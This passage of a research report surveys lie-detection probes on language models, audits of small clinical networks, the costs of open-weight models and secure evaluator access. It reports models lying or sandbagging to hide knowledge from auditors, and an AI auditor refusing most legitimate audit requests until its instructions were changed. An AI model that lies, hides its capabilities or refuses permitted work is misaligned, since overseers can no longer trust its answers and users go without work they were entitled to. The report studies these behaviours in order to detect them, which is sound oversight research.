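| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
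| Gemma 3 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers did slightly worse than 100 with one, and the best results needed both the extra transcripts and a hidden layer. But extra data fully made up for the missing layer on Gemma and more than made up for it on Mistral. Mistral therefore needs less access than Qwen, so a rule based on tests of either model would set the wrong requirement for the other. The score of 0.90 also required log-probabilities, which the newest commercial models mostly do not return. With text alone, the average was 0.86.

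Layers further from the output added 0.01 or less each on average, which may be useful for negotiating access. Full logits are roughly equivalent to the last layer's activation, so an interface that returned them might provide much of the benefit without exposing earlier layers. This is a guess, since Goyal and colleagues gave their probes only eight summary numbers from the log-probabilities rather than the full logits.

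Parts of the set-up probably make activations look more valuable than they are. The text probe received only each text's token counts, compressed to 128 numbers, so it could not use word order. It also had no general knowledge. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city can see that Llama's reply is false, and the models normally get these statements right, so a false reply was very likely a lie. The text therefore contained more evidence of lying than the probe could extract. The activations came from runs that included the instruction to deceive, so the activation probe may partly have been detecting that instruction.

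The experiment is also a weak test of whether data and compute could have closed the gap. By 3,000 transcripts, the researchers had run out of new statements and were adding more replies about the same 300 or so. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did about as well as the best probes. But an auditor could use compute in other ways, such as having a strong language model check each reply against the facts.

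### Lies of a different kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on other lies from Liars' Bench. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on new types. In one setting, a user with stated harmful intent asks a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject, and the model lies by picking an answer it does not believe. There, more access lowered the average AUROC on two of three models, from 0.57 with log-probabilities to 0.49 with all hidden layers on Llama, and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral.

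Access still helped with other lies. When the user asked only whether the model knew the answer and the model falsely said no, the score for Qwen rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with all the hidden layers. More training data slightly raised the average score on new lies for probes without hidden layers, but lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes with them. Scores probably fell for the probes with hidden layers because activations contain many signals specific to one setting, such as the presence of an instruction to deceive, and a probe trained on more examples fits those signals more closely.

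Other work has found the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector that scored 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception but 0.53 to 0.72 on unprompted deception. At the threshold used, it caught 9% of the unprompted lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. Cooney and colleagues compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. Detectors that read activations or log-probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on the models told to lie and 0.50–0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had used the same text to verify what the models believed. If the chain of thought is available and truthful, it may be more useful to an auditor than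 activations.

The three tasks differ mainly in whether the model's outputs already contain the answer. For fairness they do, but for substitution a single yes-or-no prediction is not enough. Lies fall in between, because an informed reader can spot a false statement about Bishkek but can't tell a false "I do not know the answer." from a true one. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found 190 replies with this exact wording from Llama in Liars' Bench, of which 78 were lies. They looked for a difference in the activations by adding the same scripted denial to questions that a model could answer and questions that nobody could. The resulting direction in activation space separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

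Well-chosen queries could settle many of these cases without activations. Liars' Bench determined what each model knew by asking it the questions in a neutral setting, and an auditor could do the same. This fails if the model conceals its knowledge in every setting the auditor tries, as a sandbagging model might. Goyal and colleagues note that the freedom to choose each query based on earlier answers is a resource future experiments could vary.

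### Giving the auditor a calculator

An auditor can also use compute to run experiments. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, a separate study from their query-only audits of stroke models, compared this with access to the weights. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. Some networks contained a planted relationship involving invented laboratory values, so that medical knowledge would not help an auditor guess it. In one, the risk rose only above a threshold:

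change in log-odds = 0.9 × max(0, x − 6)

A laboratory value of 9 added 2.7 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds of death by about 15. Another relationship raised the risk only when two values were both high. GPT-6 Astra had to write a simple model that reproduced the network, and it succeeded if its version of the relationship had the right direction and at least half the true strength.

Liu and Yang tested Astra with a network's weights in its prompt and no tools, with a calculator that held the weights, and with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. They also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, and asked Astra to find any group with distorted predictions.

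| What Astra had | Planted relationship, 3,457 weights | Planted relationship, 38,401 weights | Distorted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 4 of 6 runs | Not tested | 2 of 3 |
| Calculator and weights | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Calculator and predictions only | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but on larger networks it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. With the calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 runs across all sizes, including 12 in which it saw only the network's predictions. In 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, it never reported a planted relationship. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference.

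However, the black-box auditor returned exact log-odds for as many inputs as Astra wanted to test, and the largest networks had only 20 inputs and fairly smooth behaviour. Under those conditions, the outputs contain nearly all the information about the network. As with their query-only audits, the result probably does not carry over to language models.

Instructions mattered more than access in some tests. With a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair distortions, often on the grounds that the problem was underspecified. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. A script using only predictions found the distorted group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70, and its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

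Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, had Claude Opus 5.5 audit small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. From the weights alone, without tools, it named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. When it wasn't forced to give a verdict, it cleared only two of five healthy networks, a serious weakness in an auditor. The results of the black-box version of this test are more favourable than Liu and Yang suggest in describing it as worse than reading the weights. With at most 150 test requests per network, Opus 5.5 found the flaw in all five networks it tested with a hidden rule or a shifted threshold, taking two to three minutes each. Reading the weights took up to tens of minutes. Each approach found one of three hidden triggers.

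When the intended rules can be written as code, detecting flawed networks doesn't even require the language model. Nusrat and Nusrat checked all 21 networks in their main test against the written rules in 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. No such code exists for checking whether a language model is honest.

Repairs did require the weights. Opus 5.5 fixed all 16 flaws it had identified, changing a median of 3 of the 433 parameters, few enough for a physicist to check by hand. Conventional retraining changed nearly all of them. Several of the small repairs used such large weights that they failed in the lower-precision arithmetic often used to run networks, and most of those networks then stopped sending any requests to a physicist. In Liu and Yang's study, Astra's best repair of the distorted group was slightly worse than a script's.

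## Working on open-weight models: what is available and what it costs

A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model and has enough computing power can run every method described so far. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones on most measures. They had also become so large that running one required at least a full server of specialised processors. Many interpretability researchers work on much smaller and older models.

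### Who releases weights

The table shows three of the largest recent releases. The figures come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), TrustList's *Ergo*, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
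| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |

The last two columns differ because these are mixture-of-experts models. They split the second step of most layers into many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and listed public weights for the frontier models of Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released weights only for weaker models, and the institute listed none for Anthropic. Meta still releases weights, but it now keeps its best models closed. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Meta unveiled the stronger Muse Wonder without weights days before it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably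 a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released version 1.3. Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

The licence for Muse Spark Open permits internal research. It includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies that make more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement if they deploy the model. Lambert reports that the terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it. This could affect researchers who want to publish altered copies, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their 56 versions of Llama.

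Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a release cannot be undone. But researchers cannot count on future releases. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How far behind the closed models they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was then 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags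 at launch: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other measurements give longer lags for some abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, its researcher Barry finds a longer lag on hacking and computer security. The gap also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Public test questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models for tests they know.

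Amazon (2026) published scores that show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. Amazon's own Ergo scored highest among the open-weight models, at 20.5. Its lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion because Amazon made the test, but that is a less likely explanation for Fable's much larger lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the previous generation of closed models, scored only 7.3 on the same tasks. When closed models are improving quickly, an open-weight model can score far below the best of them and still be only modestly behind in time.

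For much interpretability research, a lag of a few months or even years hardly matters. Someone who wants to know how a transformer recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in France can use an old model. The lag matters more for behaviour that appears mainly in the strongest models, which may include some forms of evaluation awareness. By the time outsiders can study such behaviour in an open-weight model of equal ability, people have been using the closed model for months. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

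### Memory

The first cost is the memory to hold the model:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 140 GB of memory. Many of the processors researchers use have 80 GB, so two can hold it. A model with a trillion weights at 1 byte each takes 1 TB and needs at least thirteen such processors. Amazon offers Ergo in three precisions, and TrustList gives the download sizes. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each, which works out to 1.4 TB.

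| Model | Precision | Size | 80 GB processors needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 |
| Ergo | 4 bits | 626 GB | 8 |
| Ergo | 8 bits | 1.17 TB | 15 |
| Ergo | 16 bits | 2.22 TB | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 bits | At least 1.4 TB | 18 |

These figures are minimums. After loading the smallest version of Ergo, eight processors would have only 14 GB left in total, which is too little for serious work. The model needs memory for the text it is processing, and computing gradients takes more because the backward pass uses activations saved from the forward pass. Ordinary fine-tuning needs even more memory, usually about 16 bytes per weight, including gradients and running averages. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that comes to 1.12 TB, or fourteen processors. Training only a small adapter avoids most of this memory use.

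Compression can reduce the hardware requirements. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits per weight, so the model fits on one server with eight 141 GB Nvidia H200 processors. Meta says that two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB each can hold Muse Spark Open. The model fits at 1 byte per weight, when it takes 816 GB, but would not fit at 2 bytes.

Mild compression is often harmless for someone who only wants answers from a model, but interpretability researchers have more reason to worry because it changes the weights and therefore the activations they study. How much this matters depends on the model. According to NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3, Moonshot prepared the model for 4-bit weights during its later training, so the 4-bit version is the original. The 2.5-bit version is a modified copy, and researchers should try to confirm any finding from it on the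 original, even if that means renting a bigger machine for a day.

### Processing time and money

Rental prices vary with the provider, the processor and the length of the contract. At an illustrative rate of $3 per processor-hour, two processors for the 70-billion-parameter model cost about $4,300 for a 30-day month, and eighteen for Kimi K3 about $39,000.

Running text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per token for every weight in use:

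operations = 2 × weights used per token × tokens

For a billion tokens and 70 billion weights, this gives 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 97 hours, which costs $290. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so the same text would take about 144 processor-hours and cost about $430. The real figure would be higher, because a model spread over eighteen processors wastes more time passing data between them. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the smaller model but needs only about 50% more computation. Most of the extra expense is for memory, since a group that keeps the model loaded while its members write code and think about results pays for all eighteen processors the whole time.

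For comparison, Amazon sells text-only access to Ergo through its own API at $1 per million input tokens, so a billion input tokens cost $1,000.

### Storing activations

Storage needs vary enormously between methods. Each activation takes up

bytes = width × bytes per number

so a model with a width of 8,192 produces 16 KB per token at each layer. The earlier example of a probe used 2,000 statements and one activation from each, which comes to 33 MB and fits on any laptop. A sparse autoencoder needs far more. A billion tokens take about 16.4 TB for one layer, and 1.3 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) for all the layers if the model has 80.

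Larger models don't necessarily need more storage. Moonshot AI's description page for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168. Activations for a billion tokens therefore take 14.3 TB for one layer, slightly less than for the 70-billion-parameter model, and about 1.3 petabytes for all the layers, about the same as for that model. Researchers can avoid the storage by training the autoencoder while the model runs and discarding each batch of activations, but then they have to run the model again for every new autoencoder.

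Training the autoencoder can take much less compute than producing the activations it learns from. An autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on activations of width 8,192, has about 1.07 billion weights in its two tables. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for a billion tokens. On the processor assumed above, this takes four and a half hours, compared with 97 hours to produce the activations.

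Costs rise because a useful collection of sparse autoencoders covers many layers, sizes and settings, and often requires much more training text. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, required over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 petabytes of stored activations, according to its developers' 2024 report. Under the assumptions above, a fifth of GPT-3's computation is about 44,000 processor-hours, or $130,000. Few academic groups could spend that on a tool before starting their research, so a company helps them a great deal by publishing one.

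### Ready-made tools

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 with sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data to make it. A researcher can download the autoencoder for one layer of a small Gemma model and look at its features the same afternoon.

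In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open-source library for attribution graphs, with transcoders for small models such as Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia's website displays these graphs, lets visitors browse features, and runs natural language autoencoders. Someone with little programming experience and no specialised hardware can therefore do limited interpretability work in a browser.

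Tools like Gemma Scope 2 work only on the models they were built for. Gemma Scope 2 was released about nine months after Gemma 3, so researchers who relied on it were further behind closed models than the usual comparisons of open and closed models suggest.

The design of the newest models also makes it harder to build new tools. Each expert layer of Kimi K3 chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token and also uses two that are always on. If the model uses all 896 equally often, a given expert handles one token in 56, so a researcher who wants to study it needs 56 times as much text as for an ordinary layer. Patching is also less predictable, because a small change in an activation can switch a token to other experts, and gradients do not capture that switch.

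Kimi K3 also uses a different form of attention in 69 of its 93 layers, one that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed, and these layers have no such pattern in the usual sense. Using the method on them would require adapting it, which takes people who understand both the method and the model. Probes and steering on the residual stream are much easier to apply to Kimi K3.

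### Borrowing a model that is already running

Loading a large model is expensive, but once it is loaded, a single experiment may take less than a second. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service backed by the US National Science Foundation, therefore keeps models loaded and lets many researchers share them. They reach it through NNsight, a free library for the programming language Python. A request works like this:

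1. The researcher installs NNsight and registers for a free key.
2. They write the experiment on their own computer. It might take one prompt, read the activation at layer 40, add a steering vector, and record how the log-probability of one token changes.
3. NNsight does not carry out these operations straight away. It turns them into a plan, called an intervention graph, which specifies each operation and the point in the model where it belongs.
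4. The library sends the plan to NDIF. The server runs the prompt through the loaded model and carries out the researcher's operations when it reaches those points.
5. The server returns the values that the researcher asked to keep.

The project's website, *NNsight and NDIF*, says that users can access activations, gradients and the model's weights, and that the same code works locally and remotely. NDIF suggests developing an experiment locally on a small model before running it on a large one. This saves money and frustration, since most first attempts contain mistakes unrelated to the model's size.

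Doing the calculation on the server also reduces data transfer. Suppose a researcher wants to apply a probe to every token of 10,000 texts with 500 tokens each. Downloading the activations from one layer of width 8,192 would transfer 82 GB. If the plan includes the probe, the server can return one number per token, or about 20 MB.

NDIF lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models and says that all of its models are open for public use. A status page shows what the service currently hosts, and researchers should check it before planning a study around one model. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so neither is nearly as recent as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The service helps more with running large models than with getting access to new ones. Someone who wants activations from the newest open-weight model may still have to rent processors and may have technical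 trouble at first. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), noted that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips, which left it unclear how easily others could run it.

### What researchers actually study

*NDIF* states in its abstract that most studies of this kind use small models because computing power is limited. NDIF's developers have an interest in making this claim, since their service is meant to fix the problem, but the experiments in earlier sections are consistent with it. Most of the open-weight models in those experiments had 72 billion parameters or fewer, and some had only a few hundred million. The four models that Goyal and colleagues used for lie detection were 20 to 26 months old when the paper came out in November 2026.

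Computing power is only part of the explanation. Goyal and colleagues used models for which a public collection of lies already existed, and reusing a model makes it easier to compare results with earlier work. Small models also allow more repetitions. Bulut could fine-tune hundreds of copies of Gemma 3 270M, which gave a usable estimate of the false alarm rate. The same money would have paid for very few copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

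Companies that run open-weight models face related obstacles. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common challenge was high infrastructure or computing costs, named by 27%, while 23% named the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling. The respondents build products, so the survey is limited evidence about universities. According to Mozilla's hardware comparison, in September 2026 the best model that would run on a single server scored ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best on a single processor scored 23 points below. A research group with one good processor is therefore much further behind the closed models than Raschka's figure of 93 days.

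Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. These requirements also keep out many of the people who would study the models for safety.

### Whether the findings carry over to closed models

Only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to its internals, can directly test whether a finding about internals transfers to that model. Outsiders can at least check whether the finding holds across several open-weight models. If it doesn't, they have little reason to expect it in Claude or GPT-6.

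Some findings hold across more models than others. Dingeto's method worked to some degree on all eight models, while the direction that Al Zami and colleagues found for false denials of knowledge clearly worked on only two of four. It seems reasonable to expect that a closed model's activations also contain information about lying, but much less reasonable to expect a particular level of accuracy.

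An interpretability tool can work less well on a larger model. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* caught a small share of unprompted lies from the smaller of two models and an even smaller share from the larger. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but a researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have overestimated how well the detector worked on the larger one. When a model family comes in several sizes, repeating the experiment on each is probably the cheapest way to find out whether a result weakens as models get larger.

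Differences in training are harder to check. Developers of closed models publish little about their architecture or training, so outsiders do not know how closely any open-weight model resembles a closed one. Even a single company may train its open and closed models differently. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because people would use it without the company's own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A study of how K3.1 Pro represents hacking would therefore describe a model whose developer had deliberately altered what it learned about hacking.

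Interpretability methods transfer from open-weight models to closed ones more readily than findings do. Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder involves the same steps on any transformer, and researchers can use open-weight models to learn how often a technique fails and what makes it give misleading results. A developer or outside evaluator with access to a closed model can then apply the technique and validate it again there. This is probably the most valuable contribution of open-weight research to the study of closed models, but it depends on someone with access doing that follow-up work.

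### What a download leaves out

Most open-weight releases do not include the training data. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 lists the size of the text data, how Moonshot collected it and how it was labelled as undisclosed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Training data was decisive in the game with the hidden objective, and researchers also used it to confirm why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. Researchers who find something odd in Kimi's activations usually can't look for its cause in the training data.

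Checkpoints from the middle of training are also rare, so researchers often can't see when a behaviour appeared. A developer may publish a base model alongside the finished one, which allows the comparisons described earlier, but these show only the start and end of the later training. If the developer first taught a model to flatter users and then partly corrected this, the two sets of weights would show only the net change.

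A few organisations release their training data and code along with the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for such models, including EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the models of the Marin project. He places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between, because the company publishes much of the data but not all of it. Pythia comes with 154 checkpoints for each model, so a researcher can follow a feature through training and look up the text the model had just been trained on. Its largest model has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. For now, researchers who want a fairly complete training history have to use a weaker model, because the strong ones are released as a single snapshot.

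The weights also do not include the system prompt, filters or tools, which the host chooses. Meta recommends running Muse Spark Open with additional guardrails suited to the use. Two companies can offer products that use the same weights but behave quite differently, so findings about the weights do not replace tests of each product.

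## Why developers withhold internals, and ways to share them without sharing the weights

Research on open-weight models bears on closed ones only if someone can repeat it on them, and the developers decide who can. They have serious reasons for refusing, many of which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) collected in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. With support from Google, the researchers consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere, and rated how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but is not the main means, and "low" means it contributes little. The table shows part of their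 matrix, with a dash where they gave no rating.

| Access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it works | Tampering with it | Getting around safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |

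The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The row for reading internals covers both activations and weights, and its theft rating is high mainly because someone could copy the weights. The rating is therefore weak evidence about the risk of giving an evaluator only activations.

### Theft and copying

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they leak. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Anyone who gets a frontier model this way can use it without paying for its training, run it without the developer's filters, and fine-tune away its refusals. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the company might reasonably refuse the risk even if an evaluator offered to cover its losses.

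Evaluators can reply that LLaMA leaked because Meta gave out copies of the weights, and that most interpretability methods don't require a copy. This answers the concern about weights, but developers also worry about revealing activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an activation of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up about 131,000 bits, some of which could help a rival train an imitation.

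Internal numbers can also give away weights directly. Suppose an interface returns the numbers x that enter one multiplication inside the model and the numbers y that leave it:

y = Wx

If x has 8,192 entries, anyone who collects 8,192 independent pairs can solve for the whole table W, and one long document may supply that many. Gradients can reveal even more. For a model that computes only y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, 2), which contains all the model's weights. In a deep network, the gradient mixes the effects of many tables, so it reveals each one less directly.

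A developer can make it much harder to recover weights from activations by returning only the residual stream, since a whole attention step or MLP lies between one reading and the next. It can also run the evaluator's probe itself and return one score per token. Even if a developer refuses to share activations with a few vetted evaluators, any customer can still train a rival model on the answers to ordinary queries. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

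The developers' objection is strongest when a researcher wants to train a sparse autoencoder on their own computers. Training one for a single layer can require 16.4 TB of activations, which is several times the size of the largest open-weight models.

### Trade secrets, safeguards and staff time

Activations show how wide a model is, and a list of the available layers shows how deep it is. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be highly sensitive. Log-probabilities alone once revealed the last layer of two OpenAI models. Charnock and colleagues say that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

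They suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and limiting evaluators to the information their task requires, all of which other industries use. Evaluators who sign an agreement will still remember the designs they saw, but companies face the same problem whenever an engineer leaves for a rival. Hurel and colleagues illustrate this kind of loss with a former Google employee, not an evaluator, whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets.

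Some evaluators also want to change the model, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. An evaluator with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who studies the safety filters learns how to evade them. Anyone who breaks into the evaluator's account gains the same abilities. As a precaution, the developer can let evaluators alter only a temporary copy on its own servers, which no customer uses and which it later deletes. This protects customers from a tampered model, but an evaluator could still leave with a prompt that defeats the filters, so the developer has to choose evaluators carefully.

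Someone also has to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few staff with the right experience, and that those people may be busy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Standard terms and a dedicated contact would help. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument seems weaker, because those assessments have mostly been black-box, which requires less from a company's staff and exposes fewer of its secrets.

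Refusing deeper access also carries risk. Apollo Research warns that without it, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify strong claims about loss of control. RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

Evaluators also need to keep some information private, such as their test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores less meaningful. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has often overlooked evaluators' privacy, and that without it, their independence and results are hard to trust. A good method of sharing would therefore protect both the developer's and the evaluator's private information.

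### A research interface

Under structured access, outsiders use a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights. For interpretability, the interface could be an ordinary API with extra options. *vLLM-Lens*, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how this can work. It is an add-on to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

1. The evaluator sends a prompt and asks for activations from the residual stream, or attaches a steering vector.
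2. The server processes the prompt together with other users' requests, as it normally does to save time, and keeps track of which tokens belong to whom.
3. During the run, it copies the activations for the evaluator's tokens, or adds the steering vector to those tokens only.
4. It returns the activations along with the text.

The tool covers only the residual stream, so it does not support every method described earlier. A developer offering a similar tool for a closed model could restrict which layers are available, limit the amount of data, and make accounts expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues stress that stolen credentials and accounts left open after the work ends make every other risk worse.

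The developer has to trust the evaluator not to work out withheld information by combining many permitted answers. The evaluator relies on the developer to provide real activations from the right model. The developer can also read every prompt the evaluator sends.

### A secured room, or code that the developer runs

On-site work gives the evaluator more freedom. An evaluator who finds something odd can change the experiment the same afternoon, which is very useful in interpretability because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need to measure. The developer screens visitors, gives them temporary accounts on company machines, records what they do, and checks any material they want to take away. Charnock and colleagues mention escorts and document-review rooms as further precautions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*,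 prefer on-site work but recognise it is hard to arrange.

Visitors will remember some of what they see, so the developer must trust them. They have to take the developer's word that its machines are running the promised model, and they would struggle to hide their tests from it. Only a few people can work this way at once, and the developer chooses them. METR, an evaluation group, has placed a tester inside Anthropic under a broadly similar arrangement.

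Alternatively, the evaluator can write an experiment, debug it on an open-weight model, and send the code to the developer. Staff read the code, run it on the closed model, and return the results. This works with a model of any size and needs no new technology. But the evaluator must trust the developer to run the code unchanged, on the right model, and to report every run. The developer must check that the code doesn't leak weights through its results. Each bug requires another round of review, so an experiment that would take an afternoon in the secured room could take weeks.

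### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing replaces part of this trust with hardware. The model runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
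2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software that it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
3. The chip signs the hashes. Each party adds a fresh random number to its request for this signed report, called an attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software that they, or someone they trust, have inspected.
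5. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the code that both have approved, releases the agreed results, and shuts down.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI's questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute had used GPT-2, whose weights were already public,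 and five rows of a biology dataset.

The 2026 pilot gave the evaluators no activations. AVERI received the model's answers, which it could have got through an API, but the pilot kept the questions hidden from Google. Trask and colleagues also planned to let each side hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts called only approved functions that cannot send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this rule was too much work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code would go uninspected.

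Google also signed and verified the attestation, and the test ran in its cloud. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against the user, but in this pilot the cloud company was also the developer from which the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verifying AI development, notes that confidential computing typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Google had little reason to attack its own pilot, but an evaluator investigating a developer for misconduct would want the machine kept outside the developer's buildings.

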